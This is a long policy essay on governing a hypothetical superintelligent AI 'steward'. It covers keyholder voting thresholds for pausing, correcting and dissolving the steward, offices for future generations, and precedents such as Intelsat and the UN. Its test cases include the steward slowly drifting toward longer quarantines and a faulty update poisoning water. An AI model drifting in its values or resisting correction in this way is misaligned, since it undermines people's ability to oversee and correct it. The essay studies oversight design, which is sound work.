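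The decision would affect which people were born, because it would change who met whom and when they had children. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A woman born in 2150 might never have been born without the decision that flooded her home. But a member of parliament represents whoever lives in her district, including people who move there after the election. A representative for 2150 could speak for whoever was alive then in the same way.

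People who are not yet born will almost certainly need food, fresh water and somewhere dry to live. They will also be better off if they can make their own decision about the steward, whatever they think of it. A representative can defend that ability without guessing how they would use it. This means objecting most strongly to acts that no later generation could reverse. Dissolving the steward is one such act, and keeping it could also become irreversible if everyone forgot how to manage without it.

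### Offices that survived and offices that did not

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 to examine the long-term effects of legislation. Its head, Shlomo Shoham, could also initiate bills, according to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such offices. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* reports that the foundation argues the commission also had an informal veto over law-making.

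The commission closed in 2006. The researcher N. Teschner, quoted by the charity FDSD, attributes the closure to its cost and to a feeling among Knesset members that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had not properly separated providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". A steward's keyholders would probably make the same complaint about any representative who used her powers.

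Hungary had an independent ombudsman for future generations from 2008 to 2012, when a new constitution demoted the post to deputy under the general ombudsman. John and MacAskill conclude from the Israeli and Hungarian cases that offices with vetoes or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. They recommend starting with advisory bodies.

Two cases are weak evidence, and John and MacAskill mention another that suggests the opposite. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972, produced 750 studies but could not block anything. Congress abolished it in 1995, even though 91 percent of congressional staff in a 1990 survey had found its reports useful or very useful.

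Finland gave the task of representing people who are not yet born to a committee of its own parliament, the Committee for the Future. Other legislators have less reason to see the committee as an outside rival, but its members still have to face the next election.

Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under an act of 2015. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). The commissioner can review how 55 public bodies take account of the long term, and those bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations. Cwmbran Life reports that Mick Antoniw, a former minister who helped scrutinise the bill, thinks it was a mistake not to give the office "proper teeth".

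The office has also been slow to use its powers. Rossiter, in *Progress, challenges and unleashing transformative potential*, a study of the act's first ten years, urged the office to consider conducting a formal review. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, has since announced one on energy policy. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* describes such a review as his strongest power.

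Walker credits the act with helping to stop a motorway across the Gwent Levels, a nature reserve. Emily Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled the road in June 2019, after the government had spent more than £100 million on it. Drakeford ruled that the road would do irreversible damage to wildlife, but its cost had also risen above £1.6 billion, so he might have cancelled it even without the act.

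In November 2026 Walker called for a pause in approving AI data centres until Wales had national guidance. Stephen Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that the government promised an update on its planning policy by the end of the year, but not a pause. If Walker had objected to the dissolution of a steward, the keyholders could likewise have acknowledged his objection and dissolved the steward the next day.

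The United Nations has not filled its planned post of special envoy for future generations. In September 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and took note of a plan to appoint the envoy. Within weeks a senior official said the appointment was imminent, and in March 2025 the secretary-general said he would make it later that year, according to UN Geneva (2025). That June, the members' budget committee declined to fund the post, as Tilbury (2026) recounts in *Future Generations in Global Governance*. The UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold".

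Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, contrasts this with the European Union, which adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026 and put a named commissioner in charge. The EU plans a progress report in early 2028, and UN members will review their declaration later that year. The founders of a steward should fund the representative's office and appoint someone to it before the steward takes over, while the founders still need other people's support.

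### Giving one member of the group a different job

Researchers in Japan have tried changing the discussion among decision-makers. In an approach called Future Design, one member of a group speaks for an imaginary future generation. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested it in *Negotiating with the future* (2016), analysing the choices of 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. The students were in 60 groups of three, which formed twelve chains of five groups, with each group standing for one generation.

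The first group in a chain had up to ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen (Option A) and 2,700 yen (Option B), and to divide the money among its members. If it chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, while B left them unchanged. If all five groups chose B, each received 2,700 yen. If all five chose A, the first received 3,600 yen and the fifth received nothing from the game.

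In 35 of the groups, one member had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although she was paid in the same way as the other two. Of these groups, 21 (60 percent) chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 7 (28 percent) of the 25 groups without a representative.

The representatives also seem to have persuaded people. By the end of the discussion, 54 percent of the ordinary members in their groups favoured B, compared with 28 percent of members in the other groups. A questionnaire identified which students were "prosocial", meaning that they generally preferred cooperative or equal outcomes. A representative made little difference in groups where all three members were prosocial. Among the remaining groups, those with a representative chose B in 13 of 21 decisions, while those without one chose it in none of nine.

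Other results are less encouraging for a steward. Of the 33 representatives whose final opinion the researchers could identify, ten favoured A, which took money from the groups they represented. Only one of the seven chains with representatives chose B all five times. In the game, a later group could still prevent further losses, but no later generation could vote against a dissolution that had already happened. If each of five generations had a 60 percent chance of sparing a useful steward, the steward would survive all five about 8 percent of the time.

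Kamijo and colleagues point out that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what the professors running the experiment seemed to want. Participants could also see the next "generations" in the waiting room. One member of a group of three probably has more influence than one member of a larger body. Each group could also see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be.

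A later Japanese experiment on public finances again found a shift towards sustainable choices, but it left doubt about whether deliberation reliably promotes them and whether a person randomly assigned to represent the future can fully speak for it. Kamijo and colleagues have also taken the method to local districts in Japan, where some residents speak for a future generation when the district's plans are discussed. Keyholders could adopt the method cheaply, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

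### Four powers and one dissolution

Suppose the steward spends 2 percent of the world's income on sea defences that will mostly help people after 2150. Eight of the nine holders would rather have lower taxes, so they vote to dissolve the steward, which is enough under the thresholds proposed earlier.

The least demanding safeguard is a duty to publish an assessment. John and MacAskill describe a British bill, introduced by Lord Bird, that would require public bodies to assess how their proposals would affect future generations over at least 25 years, or explain why no assessment was needed. An assessment that stopped after 25 years would miss nearly all the benefit of the sea defences.

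John and MacAskill would set no end date and would not count a benefit for less because it came later. If the holders instead discounted the future by 2 percent a year, $1 trillion of flood damage in 150 years would count for about $51 billion today. Holders who had already decided to dissolve the steward could still publish an honest assessment and go ahead anyway.

A right to demand a review would bring in independent experts, but it would not stop a dissolution unless the holders of authority had to wait for the result. The right is more useful when the holders fail to act. If the steward were draining the groundwater and the holders ignored it, a representative of future people who could only block decisions would have no decision to block. With a right to demand a review, she could make the holders consider a correction and vote on it by a fixed date.

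A full key is poorly suited to a representative of people who are not yet born. If she were one of the nine holders, the other eight could dissolve the steward without her. If every dissolution needed her signature, she could keep a bad steward in office indefinitely, and the people she represented could never remove her. A full key would also give her a vote on two-day pauses, in which people born in 2150 usually have very little at stake.

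A delaying veto is better suited to a dissolution. The representative could suspend the decision once, for a year. During that year the steward would provide only essential services, unless the holders had enough votes to keep it fully paused. The holders could then go ahead if eight of them voted for the dissolution again. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them.

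The year between the two votes would be worthwhile only if something could change during it. Experts could finish a review, and the public could learn what the holders were giving up. If three of the nine holders left office, the second vote would need the support of at least two of the three newcomers, who had no part in the first. The holders might also agree to keep an encrypted copy of the steward so that a later generation could restart it, though someone might steal the copy.

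Eight determined holders would still get their way eventually. People in 2150 might lose their homes as a result, but the alternative is to let an official whom nobody can dismiss permanently overrule almost all the holders. The veto should also cover any correction that would permanently prevent later holders from correcting the steward. The court that decides whether a correction is really a dissolution could also decide which corrections would do this.

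### When the keyholders choose the representative

People in power usually appoint the commissioner who is supposed to restrain them on behalf of future generations. In Israel, a parliamentary committee chose the commissioner and the Speaker appointed him. In Wales, ministers appoint the commissioner who monitors them. If a steward's keyholders made the appointment, they would have strong reason to choose someone agreeable, and people not yet born could not object.

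Choosing representatives by lottery would prevent anyone from handpicking them. John and MacAskill propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, explicitly mandated to represent future generations. Members would serve for about two years and receive a high salary, perhaps as much as a national legislator's, to make them harder to bribe. In John and MacAskill's proposal the assembly would only advise, but a steward's charter could give it a delaying veto.

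Members chosen by lot would still be people alive today, and some would probably favor the present generation, as ten of the students did. Tying members' pensions to later results might help. But the pensions must not depend on the steward's survival, or members would have a personal reason to delay any dissolution.

A captured assembly would also do less harm with a delaying veto than with a permanent one. If the keyholders captured it and it never objected, future people would be no worse off than if the assembly didn't exist. If someone else captured it to protect a bad steward, a delaying veto would make a justified dissolution a year late, while a permanent veto could keep the steward in office for decades.

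The keyholders could still abolish the assembly, as the Knesset abolished its commission, or leave it without money, as UN members did with their envoy. The charter should guarantee the assembly's budget and let it use the delaying veto against its own abolition.

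## Keeping the first allocation open to change

People born in 2150 would live under the keyholders the founders chose, unless somebody had since changed the list. The keyholders themselves are usually best placed to change it, but they have the least reason to do so.

A charter entrenches a rule when it makes changing that rule harder than making an ordinary decision. Founders might entrench the list of holders so that a temporary majority can't rewrite it. But the same protection could keep the holders in place long after the reasons for choosing them no longer apply.

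### Why first holders keep their keys

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block any Charter amendment that would remove it. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. But any change the conference recommends takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

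The Council has grown only once. The Assembly adopted the change on 17 December 1963, and it took effect on 31 August 1965, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. The Council went from eleven members to fifteen, and the votes needed for a decision rose from seven to nine (*Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations*, 2009). All four new seats went to elected members, and the permanent members kept their vetoes. By the Shapley–Shubik index, the elected members' combined power rose from 1.3 percent to 1.9 percent, so the permanent members gave up almost none of their voting power by ratifying.

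The United States can block changes to members' quotas at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises. Quotas largely determine members' votes, and changing them takes 85 percent of the vote. The United States has more than 15 percent, so it has an effective veto, though the IMF gives no country a formal one. The political scientist Lipscy finds in *Renegotiating the World Order* that the IMF's voting shares have tended to favour its original members over countries that joined later.

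Lipscy argues that institutions adjust when dissatisfied members can go elsewhere. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes in both the World Bank and the IMF, and threatened to withhold money from them. It got what it wanted much faster at the World Bank. Many other bodies can give out development aid, so a donor can credibly threaten to leave the Bank. A threat to leave the IMF is less credible because there are good reasons to have only one institution managing financial crises.

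On this theory, a steward's keyholders would resist change even more than the IMF's members do, because a dissatisfied country would have no other steward to join. Each year they would also have more to lose. Suppose the steward manages 5 percent of the world's economy in its first year and 80 percent in its twentieth. The same key then covers a share sixteen times as large, and a holder who might once have given it up for a trade deal will probably want far more for it.

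### How the United States gave up its Intelsat majority

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, took votes away from its leading founder. Under the terms of August 1964, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had 61 percent of the votes. Shares shrank as new members joined, but newcomers could hold at most 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

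The agreement was explicitly temporary. Its governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The members aimed to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

They missed that date by three years. The talks began in February 1969 and deadlocked over rival proposals until Japan and Australia offered a compromise. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. No member could now cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and the American company that had managed the system lost that job after a transition. By 1996 the American share of the investment had fallen to 19 percent, still the largest, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

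The United States could have blocked the new agreement, which needed the approval of members holding two-thirds of the old shares. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate later in return for early control. American officials wanted a quick victory in the space race. They also wanted to choose the type of satellite themselves, since the wrong choice might have left poor countries without coverage. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence that it expected to lose anyway.

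Competition doesn't seem to explain the concession, since Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. This is mildly encouraging for the case of a steward, because it suggests that a dominant founder may keep a promise even when the other members have no alternative. But the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least permit them, whereas a steward might soon need very little from anyone.

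The bigger difference is that a steward's founders would probably expect their keys to become more valuable. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is likely to grow. The founders may be reluctant for the same reason, so other countries should get a binding promise before the steward takes office.

### Deadlines and reviews

MacAskill follows Intelsat in starting with temporary arrangements in his plan for Forethought. His draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years after artificial general intelligence is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first.

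The fixed date is useful because governments could argue for years about whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence. The draft lets an expert committee decide "if necessary", but a founder that liked its temporary share would want experts who were cautious about declaring that it had been built. A steward's charter would need a different starting point, because a steward is superintelligent and the five years might be over before it took office. The charter could instead count from the steward's first day in office, a date nobody could dispute.

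A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it, and the draft treaty doesn't specify one. If the members adopted the new arrangements as an amendment, they would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block every proposal with its 52 percent. Intelsat had the same weakness. Its temporary agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so the United States kept its majority during the three-year delay.

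One remedy is to reduce the founders' share of the votes each year that passes without an agreement. For example, the American share could fall by four percentage points a year, with those votes going to countries outside the founding group. After one year the United States would have 48 percent and could no longer decide ordinary questions alone. After five years it would have 32 percent and could no longer block a two-thirds vote by itself.

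The countries gaining those votes would then have a reason to stall. The founders should therefore choose a fallback that everyone could accept for decades, since it may well take effect.

A duty merely to hold a review is much weaker. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider calling a review conference at its tenth annual session, in 1955, if none had met by then, but more than seventy years later no such conference has met.

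### Votes that follow a formula

A formula can change the allocation without requiring the holders to vote to reduce their own shares. Under Intelsat's 1973 agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, each member's investment share depended on its use of the satellites. If the votes that came with a share exceeded 40 percent of the total, the board divided the excess equally among the other governors. If four governors held 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the votes, the largest would drop to 40, the next would rise to 26.7, and the other two would rise to 16.7 each.

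The cap alone would not have removed an American veto, since the other governors would have had only 60 percent of the votes and most substantive decisions needed two-thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their shares, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to block one.

Amendments similarly had two routes. They could take effect if two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the investment, approved them, or if 85 percent of the states did, regardless of investment. If all 193 UN members joined a steward's charter with the same rule, 165 of them could amend it without the richest members' approval. This seems a good protection against one powerful founder, though 29 states could still block a change by acting together.

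Members can still argue over the formula. Lipscy notes that the IMF's largest members have negotiated over its quota formulas, and that the actual quotas do not necessarily follow them. A country can also benefit from what the formula counts. Intelsat based its first shares on international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

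How much a country uses the steward would be a poor basis for allocating votes. A rich country could order pointless work to gain votes, while Malawi might use the steward very little yet depend on it for every hospital delivery. Population is harder to inflate, but governments conduct their own censuses. The steward could probably count people more accurately than governments do, but independent statisticians should check its figures, because those figures would help decide who could dissolve it.

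### Removing a holder

A holder that breaks the charter should not be able to save itself with its own vote. Intelsat applied this principle in part, since a member that gave notice to leave lost its votes immediately, and one that failed to pay its contributions for three months had its rights suspended automatically. But when members were deciding whether to expel a state for breaking its obligations, the article on withdrawal only required them to consider its defence and did not take away its vote.

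Suppose removing one of nine holders takes eight votes and the accused can't vote. All eight others must then agree, so one ally can block the removal. If the requirement is lowered to seven votes, blocking it takes two allies.

The rule becomes dangerous if a motion can accuse several holders at once. If all but one of the eligible voters must agree, a motion against four of the nine holders leaves five voters, and four of them could expel the accused. The charter should require a separate vote on each holder, with anyone expelled replaced before the next vote. The remaining holders should not choose the replacement, or they could gradually fill the council with friends.

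An independent commission could choose replacements and draw up wider reallocations. Japan and Australia played a slightly similar role in the Intelsat talks because they had only 2 and 2.75 percent of the original votes and less at stake than the United States, but they were still members with their own interests. A steward's commissioners should neither hold a key nor stand to receive one.

If eight of the nine holders must approve each of the commission's plans, any two can block every plan. But if a plan takes effect unless five holders object, the commission becomes well worth capturing. Limiting how fast the commission can move keys would reduce that danger. Correcting the steward takes seven keys, so a captured commission that could move only one every five years would need thirty years from its first transfer to its seventh. The limit would slow an honest commission just as much,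 and nine founders would keep a majority for the first twenty of those years.

### When a holder splits, merges or collapses

States may not last as long as a steward. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Security Council when it expanded in 1965, and Russia now holds that seat. If Scotland left the United Kingdom, one of the founders in MacAskill's plan, the charter would have to specify which government kept the British key.

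If a country splits, its successors should share its existing votes. Under a rule of one vote per state, a large federation could become fifty allied countries and gain forty-nine votes. If two founders merge, the new state should keep one key and the commission should reassign the other, because otherwise one government would hold both of the votes needed to block a dissolution.

A collapse is harder to deal with because several groups may claim to be the government. A court should suspend the key until it has decided between them or sent the key to the commission. While the key is suspended, dissolution would need all eight other holders to agree. The founders might accept that for a few months, but not for a ten-year civil war.

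The charter should also specify who gets a country's votes if it leaves. Under Intelsat's temporary agreement, the remaining members divided them in proportion to their existing shares unless they agreed otherwise. This default would have strengthened the largest member, the United States, whenever another country left. If Britain had left at the start with its 8.4 percent, the American share would have risen from 61 to 66.6 percent. Giving the votes to a country that has none would avoid this.

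### Making old keys useless

A vote to replace a holder has no practical effect while the steward still accepts that holder's key. If each holder has a separate key, the steward can replace the old key with the new one on its list. If the holders share one split secret, the new group must create a new one, because former holders may have kept their shares.

The new holders should test their keys before the old ones expire, and the change should take effect at a single announced moment. One group or the other must always be able to pause the steward. The order to make the change should not need a departing holder's signature, since that holder could keep its place by refusing to sign.

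Former holders could combine their old key shares to unlock any encrypted copy of the steward made before the change. The new holders would have to encrypt the steward again with a new key and destroy the earlier copies. They could never be quite sure that nobody had kept one, so the charter should limit the number of copies from the start.

### An allocation that is easy to seize

Making the allocation easy to amend would undermine every higher threshold. Suppose seven of nine holders must agree to correct the steward and eight to dissolve it, but five can reallocate the keys. Five holders could give the other four keys to their friends and then correct or dissolve the steward with nine votes. In general, if an act needs *t* holders and a reallocation needs *r*, a group can force the act with the smaller of the two numbers.

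If each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being captured, as assumed earlier, letting a simple majority reallocate authority would raise the chance of a wrongful dissolution from about one in 12 million to about one in 1,100.

The obvious remedy is to require at least as much support for a reallocation as for dissolving the steward, which here means eight holders. Seven holders who want to dissolve the steward could then no longer do so by replacing the other two. Eight holders could still replace the ninth, but they would already have enough votes to dissolve the steward.

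Reallocating authority must be subject to the same safeguards as dissolving the steward, including delays as well as vote thresholds. If an assembly representing future generations can delay a dissolution for a year, it must be able to delay a reallocation for as long. Otherwise eight holders could abolish the assembly's power and dissolve the steward the next day.

The rule also works badly if it says "all but one" instead of giving a number. Eight holders could remove the ninth without replacing it, then seven could remove the eighth, and so on until only two holders remained and either could act alone. The charter should fix the number of keys at nine and let only the commission fill a vacancy.

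The rule works much less well against founders who want to stay in power. If seven holders want to give India a key and two don't, the two can block it as easily as they could block a seizure of power. They may well want to, because each of them could lose a key or have to share control with a new holder.

The founders can avoid this by scheduling some transfers in the original charter. If the charter requires three of the nine keys to go to countries outside the founding group after ten years, the transfers need no further vote. Eight holders would have to agree to cancel them, so the high threshold would protect the newcomers. But the founders must decide in advance how to choose those countries, and they may pick a bad method.

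### Amending the amendment rule

The holders may eventually want to use the amendment rule to change the rule itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a rule could not validly authorize its own replacement, because the new rule would take its authority from the rule it contradicted. The American philosopher Peter Suber, who wrote a book on self-amendment, replied that legal systems change their amendment rules this way anyway and that people accept the results.

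The UN has avoided the problem by using one amendment rule to change another. In 1965 the General Assembly used Article 108 to amend Article 109, the rule on review conferences, and the change took effect on 12 June 1968, according to the United Nations. It raised the number of Security Council members needed to call a conference from seven to nine, to match the larger Council.

A steward that checks each order against the current rule needs a clear answer, whoever is right about the logic. The charter should state that the amendment rule applies to itself, and that changing any threshold requires as many votes as the higher of the old and new thresholds. If reallocation needs eight of nine votes, seven holders could not lower the requirement to seven and then reallocate the keys. Raising the requirement to nine, which would give every holder a permanent veto, would take all nine votes.

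The charter must also settle which threshold applies if the threshold changes during a vote. It should be the one in force when voting opened. Otherwise, holders who expected to lose a vote on dissolution could change the threshold before the count.

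## A complete design tested on five cases

Rules that look sensible individually can conflict, so it helps to test a complete charter on specific emergencies. The charter below is the author's own, not a published proposal. It divides the world into nine regions, and the governments of each region choose one holder.

- Any two of the nine holders can pause the steward for up to 72 hours.
- Any five can extend the pause to 30 days in total.
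- A correction needs the support of two-thirds of the 193 UN members (129) and a majority (501) of a standing assembly of 1,000 citizens chosen by lottery.
- Dissolution needs three-quarters of the states (145), containing three-quarters of the world's people, and the assembly's consent. A representative of people not yet born can delay it once, for a year, after which everyone votes again.

Essential services continue during a pause, and local staff take over any that the steward has to stop running. Each holder can join only one pause a year that the others don't extend. An independent court decides which rule applies to a disputed order.

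In each of the three simpler designs, one body can order any of these acts, including a pause. That body is the laboratory's board, the leader of one government, or two-thirds of all states.

### An hour to stop a fault

A faulty update makes the steward put too much chlorine in the drinking water of forty cities, and the water will reach people's homes in an hour. The laboratory's engineers take twenty minutes to notice and alert the nine holders. Suppose each holder independently has a 50 percent chance of answering and agreeing to a pause in the remaining forty minutes. The chance that at least two do so is 98 percent. Once two agree, the steward stops treating the water, and local staff take over.

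Reaching officials in a crisis may be easier than getting them to agree. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed definition of a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks.

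Holders with only forty minutes to act don't have time for that debate. The charter should list triggers in advance, such as an action likely to injure a hundred people within a day. Inspectors from outside the laboratory should be able to see what the steward is doing.

Holders can at least order a pause before deciding who is to blame, because a pause stops the chlorine whoever caused the fault. Blame did matter in an exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times in *Infinite Potential*, in which people playing senior American officials faced a massive cyberattack. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

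But the steward will resume after 72 hours, with the faulty update still in place unless someone has removed it. If removing it counted as a correction, 129 governments would have to vote on the removal. The charter should let engineers restore the last approved version without a vote, provided the inspectors confirm that the engineers changed nothing else. Without that check, the laboratory could make a correction and call it a repair.

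The laboratory alone does best in this case, because its engineer on duty can pause the steward without calling anyone first. One government could also act within the hour if its leader was awake, though perhaps by skipping its own safeguards. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a separate report in the same series, describes another RAND exercise in which some players thought that whoever built artificial general intelligence first would have a decisive advantage. They favoured an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the US government's usual processes. Giving the authority to two-thirds of states would fail, because they couldn't convene within the hour.

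### Pauses for ransom

Suppose a government controls its region's holder and bribes a second one. The two holders pause the steward, and the government demands a larger share of seabed mining rights in exchange for ending the pause.

The other seven holders refuse to extend the pause, so the steward resumes after 72 hours, and neither of the two who paused it can join another such pause for a year. Even if all nine holders behaved this way, they could stop the steward for only twelve days a year.

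The high threshold for correction also helps. Nobody can hand over the mining rights within 72 hours, because changing the steward's formula would take 129 states and the assembly. Other governments could offer money or trade instead, but they would probably not pay much to shorten a three-day pause.

Requiring two-thirds of states to agree is the safest design here, since a blackmailer would need 128 accomplices. A laboratory could keep the steward paused until it got what it wanted, or its host government could force the laboratory to do so. A government that held all the authority could order the steward to give it the mining rights without having to threaten anyone.

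### Drift that takes fifteen years

An aligned steward might slowly come to value safety more and freedom less. Suppose it confines people for an average of ten days during an epidemic in its first year, and for 5 percent longer each year after that. No single year's increase looks alarming, but after fifteen years the average is about 21 days.

Holders who compare each year with the last will probably miss this drift. The inspectors should keep a fixed set of cases from the first year, ask the steward to decide them again every year, and publish the differences. Once they have found the drift, the steward can keep working while engineers draft a correction, and the states and the assembly can take several months to vote on it.

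The composite design is more likely than the simpler ones to leave the drift uncorrected. Suppose a two-thirds majority of states would approve a justified correction 70 percent of the time and the assembly would do so 80 percent of the time, independently. Both would approve it only 56 percent of the time. If each would approve a harmful correction 20 percent of the time, requiring both cuts that risk to 4 percent. States acting alone would therefore correct drift more often but also approve more harmful corrections. They might also disagree with their citizens about this drift, because long quarantines are convenient for governments that want people to stay at home.

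The laboratory might notice the change first, since it has the old records, but its board would decide alone how much freedom everyone should have. A single government could make the same decision, and its successor could reverse it.

People may also have come to prefer the longer quarantines. The assembly is the best judge of this, provided its members see the first-year cases beside the current ones.

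### A war that cuts off four holders

A war cuts off four of the nine holders. If each of the remaining five has a 90 percent chance of being available, at least two will almost certainly be available to pause the steward. But extending the pause requires all five, and the chance that all of them are available is only 59 percent. Any one of them could also refuse. Without an extension, the five could order at most two three-day pauses that year, and a dangerous steward would be running again within a week.

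Passing the missing holders' keys to their named successors, who should live in other regions, would be safer than letting a majority of the reachable holders extend the pause. Under that majority rule, a government could lower the threshold by cutting communications to holders who disagreed with it.

Voting by states has a similar problem. If 49 or more countries in the four regions cannot vote, nobody can dissolve the steward until communications return. If 65 or more cannot vote, nobody can correct it either. These limits may be wise in wartime, when governments have unusually strong reasons to want control of the steward, but they would be disastrous if the war had damaged the steward.

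The simpler designs do worse. If ordering even a pause required two-thirds of states to agree, it would be impossible with 65 countries missing. If a laboratory held the authority and its country was at war, soldiers might soon enter its offices. If a single government held override authority and was at war, it could correct the steward to fight on its side, which is the worst outcome in any of the five cases.

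### A dissolution that India and China oppose

Suppose 191 states vote to dissolve the steward, and only India and China vote against. The motion has more than the 145 states it needs. But India and China have 34.8 percent of the world's people, so the supporting states represent only 65.2 percent, short of the required 75 percent. The motion fails before it reaches the assembly or the representative of future people.

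If India alone had objected, the supporters would have represented about 82 percent. The motion would then have gone to the assembly, and if the assembly consented, the representative could have delayed it for a year.

Lowering the population requirement to two-thirds would not help, because India and China together have more than a third of the world's people. At 60 percent the motion could pass without them, but only with governments representing 92 percent of everyone else.

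If the steward is doing its job, the rule has stopped other governments from taking it away from 2.9 billion people. If the steward is failing, two governments have kept everyone else under it. The other countries can still try to correct it, since a correction has no population requirement, but that would take a majority of the assembly, where people from India and China would have about 348 of the 1,000 seats. If all 348 voted no, 501 of the other 652 members, or about 77 percent, would have to vote yes.

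Under the two-thirds rule, the 191 states would dissolve the steward immediately. A laboratory could dissolve it regardless of what any country thought, and so could a single government.

### The four designs compared

| | Laboratory | One government | Two-thirds of states | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Nobody outside chose the board | Voters at home can replace the leader, but foreigners cannot | Every government votes, but many don't answer to their people | Governments and citizens must agree to any lasting change |
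| Time to a pause | Minutes | Minutes to a day | More than a day | Under an hour if two holders answer |
| Whom an outsider must win over | One to four people | One person | 129 governments | Two holders for a pause; 129 governments and 501 citizens for a correction |
| What a country that objects can do | Complain or sue | Complain or negotiate | Vote, and block with 64 allies | Vote, lobby its region's holder, and block a correction with 64 allies |

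The composite is never the worst of the four designs on these tests, but the table doesn't account for its complexity. In an emergency, nine holders, 193 governments and 1,000 citizens might each think that somebody else should act. Hundreds of people could also be blamed for a mistake, whereas two of the other designs have one obvious person to blame.

The design's delays can also defeat its safeguards. If the fault lies in the steward's goals, restoring an approved version won't fix it, and a correction could easily take longer than a 30-day pause. The steward would then go back to work with the same bad goals, unless the charter limited it to essential duties until the vote.

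The war in Bosnia shows how badly shared authority can work. Air strikes there needed the agreement of both a UN commander and a NATO commander, an arrangement known as the "dual key". In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a "safe area", and murdered more than 7,000 Muslims. Many of the officials involved met in The Hague in 2015 and agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015). The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that David Harland, who wrote the UN's report on the massacre, also blamed the command structure for the failure to use air power.

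The dual key was only part of the problem. The officials in The Hague also blamed an unclear mandate and governments that were unwilling to fight, and a single key would not have changed that unwillingness. But hesitation also did harm. An aide to the Bosnian Serb commander told his side's assembly that they had decided to take the town after judging that there would be no immediate international reaction.

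Any two of the nine holders can order a pause, which avoids the worst of this because no single holder can block it. Correction is closer to the Bosnian arrangement, since the states and the assembly can each block it. The holders could take turns on duty to make responsibility for pauses clearer. The holder on duty would have to record a yes or no within ten minutes of every alarm, and any two of the others could still order a pause if she said no.

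### Changing two to five

If the charter required five holders for the first pause instead of two, with everything else the same, the chance of stopping the chlorine in time would fall from 98 percent to 50 percent. In the war, all five remaining holders would have to agree to pause the steward. Blackmail would be much harder, since the government would have to win over five holders. The drift and the dissolution vote would turn out as before.

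The choice between two and five therefore depends on whether a missed emergency is worse than a few days of blackmail. Two seems better because the annual limit on pauses makes blackmail fairly easy to endure, but five might be better without that limit.

Organisations often choose such a threshold in response to their latest failure. After the cryptologists' association lost an election result because one trustee had lost a key, it lowered its threshold from three of three to two of three. Ronin, a network that handles payments for the online game Axie Infinity, had its threshold raised after a theft. In March 2022 a thief used five of its nine keys to steal 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar. The company behind Ronin, Sky Mavis, then said it would require eight of the nine, according to Fortune (2022). If a steward's holders also required eight of nine, a war that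 cut off two of them would prevent a pause.

### Surprise drills

The 98 percent figure depends on a guess that each holder will respond half the time. The founders can test this guess by calling the holders without warning, at all hours, and timing how long two valid signatures take to arrive.

Nuclear regulators already do something similar. The IAEA's simplest exercises test whether national contact points, which must be available at all times, can be reached and how fast they respond. Governments must make contact within a set time, and the IAEA also confirms their registered contact details. This kind of check would identify a holder who had changed her phone number and forgotten to report it.

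Monthly drills also let the founders find out whether the holders' absences are linked. If the holders respond independently, each half the time, fewer than two will respond in about one drill in fifty, and the chance of this happening twice in a year is only 2 percent. If it does happen twice, the founders should look for a common cause, such as a shared phone network.

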